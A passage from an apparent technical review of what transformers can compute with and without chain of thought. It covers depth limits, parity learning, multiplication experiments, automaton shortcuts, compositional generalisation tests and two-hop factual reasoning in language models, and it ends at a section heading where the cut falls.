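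A worst-case limit also allows a network to succeed on almost every input. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines how accurate a shallow circuit can be on random inputs. It uses the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. On long random lists of these, the best accuracy is essentially 1 in 60, the same as guessing. Part of the reason is that a hard list can be disguised as a random one by inserting a random rearrangement and its inverse between each pair of neighbours, then merging each into the listed rearrangement beside it. The answer stays the same, so a method that works on random lists can be made to work on hard ones. This result must also depend on an unproved assumption, because proving it without one would separate TC⁰ from NC¹.

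He and colleagues then trained small transformers, most with four layers, on lists of 8 to 128 rearrangements. Networks that wrote out the running result after each rearrangement solved lists of every length. Networks trained to answer directly did well on short lists, but their accuracy fell towards chance on longer ones, and networks with more layers handled longer lists before failing. This is what one would expect if depth is the limit. However, part of the gap could come from training, since the networks that wrote out their working were also trained on the correct result for every step.

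The team also deleted the written working of networks that had learned to use it, and accuracy fell to chance. This is weaker evidence of a limit, because training hadn't required those networks to learn another method. The same applies to larger models. Deleting the chain of thought lowered the accuracy of open reasoning models by 52 to 82 percentage points on two sets of competition-style mathematics problems, MATH-500 and AIME. Nobody knows how well a shallow circuit could do on those problems, so the drop shows that the models rely on their written reasoning but not that the problems require it.

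### How written steps add power

When a transformer writes a token and reads it back, the next pass starts from the result of the last one, so the number of sequential steps grows with each pass. To track the cups, a model can write their current order after each instruction. Each pass then only has to apply one instruction to the latest order, which takes a fixed amount of work.

The content of the written tokens matters. The dots used by Pfau and colleagues, described in the first section, gave a model more positions to compute at, which helped because their task can be done in parallel. But a row of dots is known in advance, so the network can process all of it at once and gains width without depth. A proof by He and colleagues shows that replacing a chain of thought with filler, or with anything else a shallow circuit can produce from the question alone, limits a model to what shallow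 circuits can do. Splitting a task can therefore add both parallel and sequential computation, but only feeding results back adds the sequential kind.

Several theorems measure the gain:

| Bits per number | Steps written | What the transformer can solve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| constant | none, or about log n | only problems in AC⁰ |
| about log n | none, or about log n | only problems in TC⁰ |
| constant | T | every problem that circuits of T gates solve |
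| about log n | r, where r is at least n | everything a computer solves in r time steps, and nothing that needs much more than r² |

*LED* (2026) gives the limits in the first two rows and reports that about log n written steps do not raise them. Zhiyuan Li and colleagues proved the third row in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), for networks whose embeddings grow with log n. The last row is another result of Merrill and Sabharwal, from *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). The "computer" is a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Their construction assumes that attention spreads evenly over the highest-scoring positions and ignores the rest, and that the network can normalise several parts of its internal state separately.

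*Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Guhao Feng and colleagues, 2023) applied this kind of analysis to school mathematics. If TC⁰ differs from NC¹, a transformer with fixed depth and log-precision numbers cannot directly evaluate arithmetic expressions or solve systems of linear equations at every input length unless its size grows faster than any power of that length. A transformer of constant size can do both if it writes out the intermediate steps.

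Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, prove that more steps always add power once there are at least n of them. Even going from n steps to n^1.01 lets transformers solve new problems. If it did not, Le and colleagues show, going from n^1.01 to n^1.02 would not help either. They show this by padding inputs with meaningless symbols, which makes the inputs longer and so allows the model more steps. Repeating the argument would make n steps as good as n⁹. The conversion between written steps and computer time in the table's last row rules that out, together with a 1965 theorem that computers can solve more problems when given enough extra time. The proof makes roughly the same assumptions about the network as Merrill and Sabharwal's and relies on no unproved conjecture.

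All these theorems say that suitable weights exist. They do not say that training will find them.

### The parity of 1011

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. One way to find the parity of 1011 is to read it one bit at a time and keep a running value. The first bit sets the value to 1, the 0 leaves it at 1, the next 1 flips it to 0, and the last 1 flips it back to 1, which is the parity of the whole string.

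Parity separates the two obstacles. It is in TC⁰, since a circuit can count the 1s and check whether the total is odd, so the theorems on depth do not rule it out at log n bits of precision, and the difficulty there is in learning it. At constant precision, one pass provably cannot compute parity, because parity is outside AC⁰.

In the version theorists study, only some of the bits count, and the learner isn't told which. Say there are 30 bits, and each training example is a random string labelled with the parity of the bits that count. There are 2³⁰ possible subsets, about a billion, and every wrong one scores exactly 50%, even if it is nearly correct. For example, if bits 1, 3 and 4 count and the learner uses only bits 1 and 3, its answer is wrong whenever bit 4 is 1, which is half the time.

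Gradient descent depends on small improvements, and here it has almost none to follow. At each step, training uses the gradient to decide how to adjust the weights. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017), Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Ohad Shamir and Shaked Shammah showed that for n bits, the gradient's variance across the possible secret subsets is at most 2⁻ⁿ times a measure of its overall size. With 30 bits, the gradient is almost identical whichever subset is the right one, and rounding errors and the random choice of examples obscure the difference.

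The examples do contain the answer, since each one is a linear equation modulo 2 and Gaussian elimination usually recovers the subset from a little over 30 of them. So parity is hard for gradient descent but not for every method, much as Elser's algorithm could recover an automaton's rule from two states several steps apart. The argument also depends on the subset being unknown, so the bound would not apply to a network whose design assumed that every bit counts equally.

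Now suppose each example also gives the running parity of the secret bits. The first intermediate value after the starting bit depends on two of the 30 bits, and there are only 435 pairs. Each later value depends on the one before it and a single new bit, which leaves fewer than 30 options. Step supervision replaces one search through a billion subsets with a series of small searches, and progress on any one of them provides a training signal.

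Wies, Levine and Shashua, whose general theorem appeared in the first section, used this problem as their main example. They proved that a recurrent network can learn it by gradient descent when the intermediate values follow the input. Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki extended the result to a one-layer transformer in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024). Without intermediate targets, any finite-precision gradient method needs very many updates. If training includes those targets and supplies the correct earlier values at each step, one update is enough. When the network must continue from its own earlier values, it can still learn efficiently, but it needs additional data for checking the intermediate steps.

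In *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (2023), Eran Malach showed that even a linear next-token predictor, which only adds up weighted inputs before choosing a token, can learn to approximate anything a computer can calculate efficiently, provided that the training texts spell out suitable steps. For example, a weighted sum of two bits, u and v, cannot compute whether they differ. But if the text first states u AND v, the answer is u + v − 2(u AND v), which is a weighted sum. Simpler networks need more of these intermediate steps in their training texts.

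These results apply to networks that start without relevant knowledge and are trained on random strings. With four bits, there are only 16 subsets and 16 strings, so a network can memorise everything, and a pretrained model may already be able to count. The theorems explain why training only on final answers can fail for long chains of steps, but they do not predict whether a particular model will learn a short chain.

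### When training on written proofs helps

A large experiment found that training on written steps helped least when a problem took many steps, though it ought to help most there if written steps add both depth and targets. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) built a set of over 23 million statements in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if … then", each with a proof that the statement is true or false. They fine-tuned language models from three families (Qwen2.5-Coder, Gemma 3 and Llama 3), training one version to write the proof and then the verdict, and another to give the verdict immediately. They trained on statements with proofs up to the median length in each set and tested on statements with longer proofs.

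The four sets differ in breadth, meaning how many different statements there are of a given size, and in depth, meaning how many steps the proofs take:

| Set | Question | Shape | Better version on longer proofs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full | Is this statement true, whatever its form? | broad, shallow | proof first |
| Imply | Is this statement, built only from "if … then", true? | broad, shallow | proof first |
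| Or | Does this proposition occur in a list joined by "or"? | narrow, deep | direct verdict |
| Pigeonhole | Must two pigeons share a hole? | fairly narrow, deepest | direct verdict |

In the title, the round loaf stands for the broad sets and the long thin loaf for the deep ones. On the broad sets, the advantage of writing proofs was clearest in larger models. But on the pigeonhole set, the direct version of a seven-billion-weight model beat the proof-writing version by as much as 50 percentage points. All three families showed the same reversal.

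On the deep sets, the proof-writing models generally gave fewer wrong verdicts than the direct models, but they often failed to finish a proof and so never reached a verdict. Much of the 50-point gap therefore seems to come from trouble with very long outputs rather than bad reasoning, though some of their correct verdicts followed invalid proofs.

The direct models may also have done well because the problems need fewer steps than Tong and colleagues count, since their count covers every step of a fixed search procedure, including dead ends. To answer an "or" question, a model only has to check whether an item is in a list, which attention can do by comparing the item with every entry at once. To answer a pigeonhole question, it has to determine whether each pigeon can have its own hole among those open to it. Matching algorithms can do this quickly, although the logical proofs can be exponentially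 long. So the experiment doesn't contradict the theorems about depth, which concern problems that have no short parallel solution. On these sets, the written proofs may have made the models take more steps than necessary.

To study the reversal in a simpler setting, Tong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers to judge whether one symbol leads to another. The symbols formed B separate chains of equal length. One version answered directly, while the other first listed every symbol in a chain. As the number of chains grew, the direct version's accuracy on distances longer than those in training fell in proportion to 1/B², while the listing version's stayed high. But longer chains were harder for the listing version. Doubling the network's width made the longest chain it could learn about 1.4 times as long, compared with twice as long for the direct version. The relevant symbol was diluted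 among more irrelevant ones as the list grew.

A summary on the Kempner Institute's website, also titled *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), gives this dilution as the likely reason long traces hurt performance. The paper is rightly more cautious, because the large models' main problem was failing to stop, which the small task does not reproduce. All the proof-writing models also learned from fixed proofs, which included dead ends. Models trained by reinforcement learning generate their own working and could learn to write less of it, but Tong and colleagues did not test any.

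## Does a right answer show that the steps were composed?

A right answer is weak evidence of composition, because a model can reach it in other ways. To answer 4,812 × 7,305 = 35,151,660, a model may have memorised the whole product, or large fragments such as 4,812 × 5 = 24,060 that it fits together. It may use statistical cues, predicting the final 0 from 2 × 5 = 10 and the leading 35 from 4.8 × 7.3 ≈ 35. It may also use a correct method whose steps differ from those of long multiplication. Memorised products don't help with new questions, memorised fragments fail when a question needs rare ones, and statistical cues fail on the middle digits. A correct method with different steps may never fail, so it is the hardest to distinguish from long multiplication.

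### Fragments of a calculation

The best-known argument that language models match fragments comes from *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023). The team drew each task as a computation graph, in which each point is a value and arrows lead to it from the values it depends on. For 7 × 49, arrows from 7 and 9 lead to 63, which splits into a written 3 and a carry of 6. Arrows from 7 and 4 lead to 28, adding the carry gives 34, and joining 34 to the 3 gives 343. The graph's depth is the length of its longest chain of arrows. The team drew similar graphs for logic puzzles and an optimisation problem.

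ChatGPT got 55% of products of two three-digit numbers right and GPT-4 got 59%, but accuracy fell to nearly zero as the numbers grew towards five digits. Researchers then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million products. It became almost perfect on new products of the sizes it had been trained on, but did badly on larger ones. The same happened when the training examples included written-out working. Some networks start to generalise long after they have learned their training examples, so the researchers also kept training for 420,000 updates, but this didn't help.

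To predict which cues a model would learn, Dziri and colleagues used a measure called relative information gain. For a digit Y of the product and a part X of the input, it is

(H(Y) − H(Y | X)) / H(Y),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains once X is known. The value is 1 if X settles Y and 0 if X is no help. The last digits of the two numbers settle the last digit of the product, and their first digits narrow down its first digit. The models did learn these cues, which helps explain why wrong answers were often partly right.

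Dziri and colleagues counted how often the whole sub-calculation behind each intermediate value in a model's working had appeared in training. These sub-calculations were much more common in training for questions the model answered correctly than for those it got wrong. This suggests that models reuse fragments of their training data, but it is only a correlation, and some of it may arise because common sub-calculations are also easy ones, such as those with many zeros. Stronger evidence comes from multiplying four-digit by two-digit numbers, a size left out of training. There, 82.3% of the models' correct final answers came with at least one mistake in the working, so those answers cannot have come from carrying out the written steps correctly.

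### Multiplying without written steps

*Faith and Fate* suggested that transformers may be inherently limited on tasks like these. A year later, GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019 with 117 million weights, was multiplying nine-digit numbers without writing any steps. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, first trained it to write out long multiplication before the answer. They then deleted the written steps from the training examples a few tokens at a time, starting from the left, and kept training until only the question and answer remained. For 12 × 34, the model at first writes 48 + 360 and then 408, and at the end writes only 408. (It writes all numbers with the lowest digit first.)

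These are the shares of products that each model got completely right:

| Model and method | 4 × 4 digits | 5 × 5 | 7 × 7 | 9 × 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4, answer only | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4, written steps | 77% | 44% | 3% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Small, trained on answers only | 29% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Small, written steps | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-2 Small, steps gradually removed | 100% | 95% | 95% | 99% |

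GPT-4 saw five examples in its prompt, while the team trained GPT-2 on 808,000 products of each size. There are about 8 × 10¹⁷ pairs of nine-digit numbers, so GPT-2 cannot have reached 99% by memorising products. At 11 × 11 digits, the model could no longer absorb all the steps. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) describes an earlier method, which trained a network to predict the internal states of a teacher model that writes its steps. Deng and colleagues report that this method reached 97% at four digits but only 10% at five.

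Once the steps are removed, the model has no extra tokens to compute with and no written intermediate results to read back. It can still benefit only from having practised the steps during training. Step supervision can therefore be enough for multiplication at these sizes. This agrees with the first section's experiment, in which Bai and colleagues trained a network's internal state to predict running sums.

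They also compared a two-layer network trained by gradual removal with one trained only on answers. The answer-only network got about 81% of the digits right but only about 1% of the products. It first learned the highest digit and the two lowest, then the third-lowest, and never learned the four in between. Cues similar to those in *Faith and Fate* probably produced most of its correct digits.

The network trained by gradual removal got every test product right, and it appears to build them from parts. In its first layer, each attention head attends to one digit from each number and stores information about their product at an earlier position in the text. The second layer collects the products needed for each digit of the answer, including a₂b₀, a₁b₁ and a₀b₂ for the hundreds digit, where a₀ and b₀ are the units digits. A linear readout also recovered the running sum for each column far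 more accurately from this network than from the other network.

Bai and colleagues conclude that ordinary training fails because the middle digits depend on many digits spread across the input. Wei (2026) argues in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* that this dependence comes from how researchers pose the task. Wei laid out the products of all pairs of binary digits on a grid, so that each step of the addition involves only neighbouring cells. A network with 321 weights learned this step from numbers of two to six bits. It correctly multiplied every tested pair of numbers, up to 4,096 bits, when it was run repeatedly with its outputs rounded after each step.

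This shows how simple the steps are, but not why a transformer fails when it has to answer directly. The network here is given the partial products in its grid, supervision on each step, rounding, and as many passes as it needs. Other types of network, including transformers, also learned Wei's single step perfectly but failed when run repeatedly on larger grids.

A change in formatting challenges Bai and colleagues' explanation more directly. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained six-layer transformers on a million products of numbers with up to four digits, without intermediate targets. In the only run without spaces between digits, the network got 1% of new products right. Three runs with spaces reached 78%, 80% and 89%. The spaces put related digits further apart, so distance alone cannot be the obstacle. The team suggests that each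 space gives the network a position where it can prepare the next digit without also representing the previous one. But spaces also add computation, as the dots did in Pfau and colleagues' experiment, and the team has not tested the two explanations separately.

The result also casts doubt on a claim about depth in *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026), which describes a six-layer model that writes out correct partial products but adds them incorrectly. For 983 × 43, it answered 43,992 instead of 42,269. The paper argues that adding as many as nine numbers at once takes more than six layers. However, Satariyan and colleagues' networks also have six layers and fewer than half as many weights, and multiplying two four-digit numbers requires adding the products of 16 pairs of digits. Training or formatting seems a likelier cause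 of the errors than depth.

Large commercial models have improved since 2023, but their errors can still be surprising. In January 2026, Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, asked GPT-5.2 for products with the instruction to answer with only the integer. It got all 15,876 products up to 126 × 126 right. On 127 × 82 it answered 10,314 instead of 10,414, which looks more like a slip in carrying than a failure of memory. (OpenAI has released several stronger models since.)

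Sato also tested seven sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model, on products up to 99 × 99. The correlation between accuracy and how often the numbers appear in a large collection of web text was 0.27 for the smallest model and 0.04 for the largest. Sato takes this as a sign that larger models rely less on memory and more on an algorithm. That may be true, but the largest model got 98.6% of the products right, which leaves little variation for frequency to explain.

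The same doubt applies to broader tests of what models can do without writing out their reasoning. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff gave models from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5 questions from 43 benchmarks to answer without written reasoning. GPT-5.5 succeeded half the time on questions that take people about three minutes. The length of question on which models succeed half the time has doubled roughly every year since 2019. Some of the questions test factual recall, so this length is an imperfect measure of reasoning, as Ward and colleagues acknowledge.

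### Exact answers by a different route

Some methods give the right answer every time without computing the intermediate steps. Applying the two-bit table f from the first section twice turns 00 into 11, 01 into 10, 10 into 01 and 11 into 00, which is the same as flipping both bits. A network that has learned to flip both bits therefore computes f(f(x)) correctly without computing f(x).

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied how networks can save steps on a large class of tasks. A finite automaton has a fixed set of states and a rule for moving between them:

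qₜ = δ(qₜ₋₁, σₜ)

Here qₜ is the state after t inputs, and σₜ is the t-th input. For example, in tracking five cups, the state is their current order and each input is a rearrangement. The obvious method is to work out q₁, then q₂, and so on, which would take a transformer about T layers for T inputs.

The pairwise merging described in the previous section is much faster. It works because composition is associative, so the grouping of the steps does not affect the result. To apply f, then g, then h, one can start by merging either f and g or g and h. Each input to an automaton defines a table that gives a new state for every old one, and merging two such tables produces another table of the same size.

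Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer can do this for any finite automaton with a number of layers proportional to log T and a width that depends only on the number of states. For many automata, a fixed number of layers works for every T. This result relies on a 1965 theorem by Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes, which breaks automata down into simpler parts. If the parts are only counters and memory cells, each needs just one transformer layer. The five cups do not break down this way, which is why the limit in the previous section applies to them.

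Merging tables in pairs should count as composing, because the network uses the table for each step, keeps the steps in order, and can handle any list of known steps, including lists it has never seen. But it does not keep a running state that it updates after each input. A researcher who searched its layers for q₁, q₂ and q₃ in succession might not find them, and could wrongly conclude that the network had memorised its answers.

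Flipping both bits gives the right answer whenever f occurs twice in a row, but it does not help compute g(f(x)). So an exact answer to one composite does not show that a network can combine the same steps in other ways.

Counting falls somewhere in between. To find the parity of a string, a transformer can count all the 1s at once, then convert the count to odd or even. This method is sound because the order of the bits doesn't matter, but an ordinary network may have to learn the conversion separately for each count. If its training strings contained 30 to 70 1s, it has no basis for converting a count of 90.

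Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on sequences of 100 inputs from 19 automata. The best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on every automaton, although training was unstable. There were far too many possible sequences to memorise. But when they changed the proportion of 1s in the parity task, accuracy fell, and it was low for counts of 1s that had been rare in training. Accuracy also fell on longer strings. A recurrent network kept perfect accuracy on both tests, as did a transformer trained to write out each state and to attend mostly to recent positions.

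These failures suggest that the parity networks were counting, but the team does not claim that trained networks use the constructions in its proofs. The clearest match between the two was on a task about moving left and right along a line with walls at both ends, where some attention heads picked out the most recent contact with a wall, as the construction does.

### New combinations of known functions

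A network that has learned reusable steps should be able to combine them in patterns missing from training. *CTL++* (Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2022) tests this with a task built from the lookup tables of the 2018 study. The task uses eight symbols and a set of one-to-one functions on them. Each function has a single-letter name, so "d a b 3" means d(a(b(3))).

The team divided the functions into two groups. In variant A, neighbouring functions in a training chain always come from different groups, while test chains use only one group. Variant R reverses this, training on chains from a single group and testing on chains that alternate. In both variants, training also includes each function by itself, so it covers every step. These are the average scores over 25 runs, where guessing would give 12.5%:

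| Network | Variant A | Variant R |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two-way recurrent network | 95% | 100% |
| Transformer with shared layers | 21% | 75% |
| Neural data router | 34% | 75% |

All three networks were essentially perfect on new chains like those they were trained on. The neural data router, a modified transformer, had also scored perfectly on the older version of the test, in which test chains are longer than training chains. The recurrent network had passed that version too, and it largely passed this one, so the older test was not always misleading.

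Csordás and colleagues found the cause by comparing the internal vectors that different functions produced for the same output symbol. In one failed run of the neural data router on variant R, functions in the first group all produced one representation of the symbol 6, and functions in the second group produced another. Each group had learned to process only its own representation, so when a test chain passed a 6 from one group to the other, the next function could not process it correctly. Successful runs had a single representation for each symbol.

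A clean restatement would solve this problem. If the network output "6" and then took it as input, both groups would receive the same input. Since training included every function alone, iterated prediction should work even for the networks that failed, although the team did not test this.

A third variant measures how much the groups must overlap in training. The model trains on two pipelines that are separate except for some shared functions, which accept outputs from both. It is then tested on feeding outputs from one pipeline into the other. For perfect accuracy, 16 of the 32 functions had to be shared, and each shared function had to receive six of the eight symbols from both pipelines. Real data would rarely provide so much overlap.

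Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scale leads to compositional generalization*, reached a more optimistic conclusion with a different design. They generated tasks from M modules, each of which is a table of weights Θₖ. A task selects up to K modules, multiplies each by a number zₖ between 0.5 and 1, and adds them up:

y = Ω · max(0, Σ zₖΘₖx)

The final weights Ω are the same for every task. An ordinary multilayer network has to predict y from x and a description of the task. The team trained it on some combinations of modules and tested it on others.

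Performance on unseen combinations of modules improved with more training tasks and with larger networks, even though a larger network can also memorise more. With 16 modules and up to three per task, the networks achieved an R² between 0.95 and 1.00, where 1 is perfect. This held for six ways of describing the task, including a sentence and a set of worked examples. The number of training tasks needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. Redhardt and colleagues also proved that, for a given accuracy, a network can represent the whole family of tasks with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to the number of modules.

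Scale helped only if training covered the modules well. Networks failed if a module was missing from training or if the modules fell into groups that never appeared together. In the second case no learner could be sure of succeeding, because the training data fit more than one rule. For example, suppose two hidden units contribute equally to the output. Swapping their weights in every module of one group leaves the tasks within that group unchanged but changes tasks that mix the groups. A few very common modules did no harm, but a few very rare ones lowered the scores.

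The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In variant R of *CTL++*, the groups never mix in training, and Redhardt and colleagues would also expect poor generalisation there. But the cases differ, because training on each function separately does determine the right answers in *CTL++*, and the recurrent network produced them.

Variant A is the better test of whether the papers disagree. Its training chains mix the groups constantly, but the transformers did even worse on it. This is probably because the functions in *CTL++* are applied one after another, so each takes the previous one's output as input. The modules in Redhardt and colleagues' tasks all act on the same input, and their effects are added together. No module takes another's output as input, so incompatible representations cannot arise between them. Their results show that a network can learn to combine parts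 through scale, but not whether scale would help with steps applied in order.

### Tests that tell the routes apart

Testing on held-out combinations of steps rules out memorisation of whole combinations. To rule out memorisation of large fragments as well, the test questions must also contain pairs of neighbouring steps that do not occur in training, as in *CTL++*. The training data should still determine the answer, since otherwise a failure is little evidence about the network. A network that merges tables in pairs will correctly pass this kind of test.

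Testing on longer chains reveals methods that depend on the lengths or counts seen in training, such as the counting that the parity networks appeared to use. Passing is strong evidence that a network has learned a reusable step, but the neural data router passed on longer chains and failed on new patterns, so researchers need both tests. Failing is harder to interpret because a network can compose steps and still have too few layers for a longer chain. For example, a network with enough layers for seven rounds of merging can compose 128 steps but will fail on 1,000.

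Neither test shows which intermediate values a network uses. A readout like the one Bai and colleagues trained can show that a value is present, but the value may have no effect on the network's answer. To test whether it does, researchers can change the value inside the network and see whether the answer changes as it should. In activation patching, they run the network on two questions, copy part of its internal state from the first run into the second, and let the second run continue.

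Satariyan and colleagues replaced internal states in their multiplication networks to change the carry. Say the digit products in the thousands column add up to 47 and the incoming carry is 10. The total is 57, so the network should write 7. If the replacement state comes from a question where the column also adds up to 47 but the carry is 5, the total becomes 52, and the network should write 2. After the fifth of six layers, replacing the state at one position, the space before the digit, changed the answer as predicted in 84% of cases. Replacing the state at any other position had almost no effect. When the team varied the size of the change in the carry and replaced the state at that position in the first five layers, the digit shifted by the right amount in 95–100% of cases.

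The network therefore computes an intermediate value and uses it, at least in this column. The evidence is weaker for the next three columns, where replacing the state at the corresponding position had only part of the expected effect. In two of them, the carry seems to form at a neighbouring position first.

The experiment also cannot show whether the copied state holds the carry or the column's total. Because the team matched the questions on the sum of the digit products, both possibilities predict the same digit. Copying from a question where that sum is 44 and the carry is 5 would distinguish them. The network should write 2 if the state holds only the carry (47 + 5 = 52) and 9 if it holds the total (44 + 5 = 49).

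## Can language models combine two known facts without writing down the first?

Sometimes they can, but much less reliably than when they write the first fact down. On one set of two-hop questions whose facts it knew, GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, got 93% right when it could reason in writing and 8% when it had to answer immediately. In a similarly hard test from January 2026, the best model got 46% right with an immediate answer, and 60% when its prompt included meaningless text. Scores also depend heavily on the kind of fact and how the model learned it.

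### Twenty short chains

To name the capital of the country where *Hamlet* takes place, a model needs to know that the play takes place in Denmark and that Denmark's capital is Copenhagen. *Hamlet* is the head entity, which the question names. Denmark is the bridge entity, which is the answer to the first hop and the subject of the second. Ofir Press and colleagues introduced the compositionality gap, the share of two-hop questions that a model gets wrong when it answers both single-hop questions correctly.

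Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, wrote 20 chains of this kind and put them to three small open models. Each model answered the two hops separately and then the combined question in two wordings:

| Model | First hop | Second hop | Combined, wording 1 | Combined, wording 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20/20 | 20/20 | 12/20 | 14/20 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 19/20 | 20/20 | 12/20 | 11/20 |
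| Gemma-3-1B | 20/20 | 20/20 | 11/20 | 11/20 |

Qwen3-1.7B got all 40 facts right, so all 20 questions count towards its gap, which is 40% (8 failures) on the first wording and 30% (6 failures) on the second. The second wording relied on the same facts, but with it the model got two more questions right and made no new mistakes. The models' typical mistake was to answer with the bridge, giving "Denmark" as the capital of Hamlet's country. The percentages are rough because there were only 20 questions, and eight failures are compatible with a true gap anywhere between about 22% and 61%.

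Even the 12 correct answers may overstate how often the model combined two facts. One of the chains runs from the Eiffel Tower to France to Paris, and a model that associates the Eiffel Tower with Paris gets this right without using France.

### Answers a model may have seen whole

Language models learn most of their facts in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which they learn to predict an enormous collection of text. If the head and the answer often occur on the same page, a model can link them directly. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge is 1984 and the answer is the United States, but a model could also produce that answer because her name so often appears near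 that country's in its training text.

Yang and colleagues generated about 100,000 questions and removed every one whose head and answer appear together in any of 4.8 billion documents, which left 7,232 questions. The documents came from six public collections, used as a stand-in because most companies do not publish their training text. For each model, the team then counted only questions for which the model got both single facts right, and dropped those where it wrote out the bridge before answering. The team also dropped questions that the model still answered correctly with the head removed, because a model that names the right Olympic host without being told whose birth year is meant must be guessing.

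Of the 41 models tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did best, answering 8.4% and 7.6% of the remaining questions correctly. But the results varied widely with the type of bridge. When the bridge was a country, such as in a question about the national anthem of the country where a certain university is, the two models got 82.6% and 84.5% right. When it was a year, such as in a question about who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year a certain person was born, they got 6.7% and 5.7% right.

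The low overall scores therefore mostly reflect questions about years. By the paper's counts, 6,975 of the 7,232 questions have a year as the bridge and only 166 have a country, largely because the filter removes far more questions of some types than of others. The same models would have scored about five times as high on a test with equal numbers of each type. The high scores for countries are based on at most 166 questions.

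When GPT-4o could reason in writing, it got 92.8% right overall, and its scores for countries and years differed much less. So the models could use facts about years once the year was written down. Yang and colleagues suggest that pretraining text presents facts about a country together, or already combined, more often than facts about a year, which may teach models to combine facts about countries, but they did not test this.

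Average scores were about three times higher on a comparison set that had the same mix of question types but had not been filtered to remove shortcuts. The team also checked a set of questions about celebrities that Press and colleagues had used to measure the gap. In 85% of them, the head and answer occur together in a single public text collection.

The strictest check is to confirm from the training text that the model never saw a given head and answer together. Yang and colleagues could do this for OLMo 7B, a small model whose developers published its training text in the order the model read it. They found 110 cases in which OLMo knew both single facts at some point in training and was unlikely to be guessing. In 13 of these, it also answered the two-hop question correctly at some point, and in 12 of the 13 it had learned the single facts first. A small model can therefore combine facts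 it has only seen separately, but it rarely does.

### Couples who do not exist

Researchers can also rule out memorised answers by teaching a model invented facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) invented 693 triplets of a person, that person's spouse and the spouse's city of birth. In one, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing. The two-hop question is where Russ's spouse was born.

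The team fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on these facts, which means they trained the finished models further on a small, specialised dataset. To show the models how to combine facts, the training examples for 450 triplets included both single facts and the two-hop question, answered once with written reasoning and once immediately. For the other 243 triplets, the team trained the models only on the single facts and kept the two-hop questions for the test. Each question appeared in 30 wordings, which made 68,580 training examples.

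All four models learned the single facts, and they answered the unseen two-hop questions well when they could write out the spouse's name. When they had to answer immediately, without writing the name, they did no better than chance. Throughout training, the two open models gave the correct city about the same probability as a city taken from another test question, so these models had not even partly learned the skill.

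Balesni and colleagues then tried two ways of helping Llama 3 8B combine facts internally. One was to control the order in which its layers store them. A network's layers run in a fixed order, so if the model recalls that Russ's spouse is Hay in layer 20 but stores Hay's birthplace in layer 10, the name arrives too late to look up the birthplace. The team trained only the lower layers on marriages and only higher layers on birthplaces, then trained all the layers on two-hop questions, and ran through the whole sequence twice. Immediate answers stayed close to chance. The original result had already made storage order an unlikely explanation, because if facts settle in layers at random, about half of the pairs should already be in the right order.

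The other attempt used step supervision. When the model read a two-hop question, an extra training signal pushed its internal state in layer 10 of 32 towards the name of the bridge. The model learned this perfectly for the couples whose two-hop questions it practised on, but the learning did not carry over to the other couples, and accuracy did not improve. The bridge hardly ever appeared in the model's internal state on the test questions, so the result is little evidence of what a model would do with the bridge if it had it. The signal also did not reward using the bridge to look up the birthplace, as the team acknowledges.

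In the first section's multiplication experiment, by contrast, supervising an internal state raised accuracy from under 1% to 99%. A likely reason is that a running sum follows the same rule for every pair of numbers, so practice on some pairs helps with all of them. No rule determines who is married to whom, so a network can learn the right internal state for 450 couples one at a time without learning to look up a spouse.

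### When the facts share a page

The same fictional facts gave better results under easier conditions. When Balesni and colleagues put each marriage and the matching birthplace in one training document, Llama 3 8B answered some of the unseen two-hop questions without writing down the first fact. It also answered some without special training when the facts were in its prompt, mixed with those of ten other couples.

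Success with shared documents is weak evidence of composition because, as the team points out, if "Russ" and "Showing" occur in the same text, the model can learn to predict one from the other. Yang and colleagues designed their filter to exclude this association, so the two papers' results support each other. Scores fell by two thirds when Yang and colleagues removed shared pages from their test, and rose from chance when the team added shared pages to the training data.

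The effect is also fragile. Putting sentences about Russ's height and love of climbing between the two facts did little harm. Putting facts about three other couples there lowered accuracy, and facts about ten couples reduced it to chance, although the model still gave the correct city a somewhat higher probability than a random one.

### One invented fact and one real one

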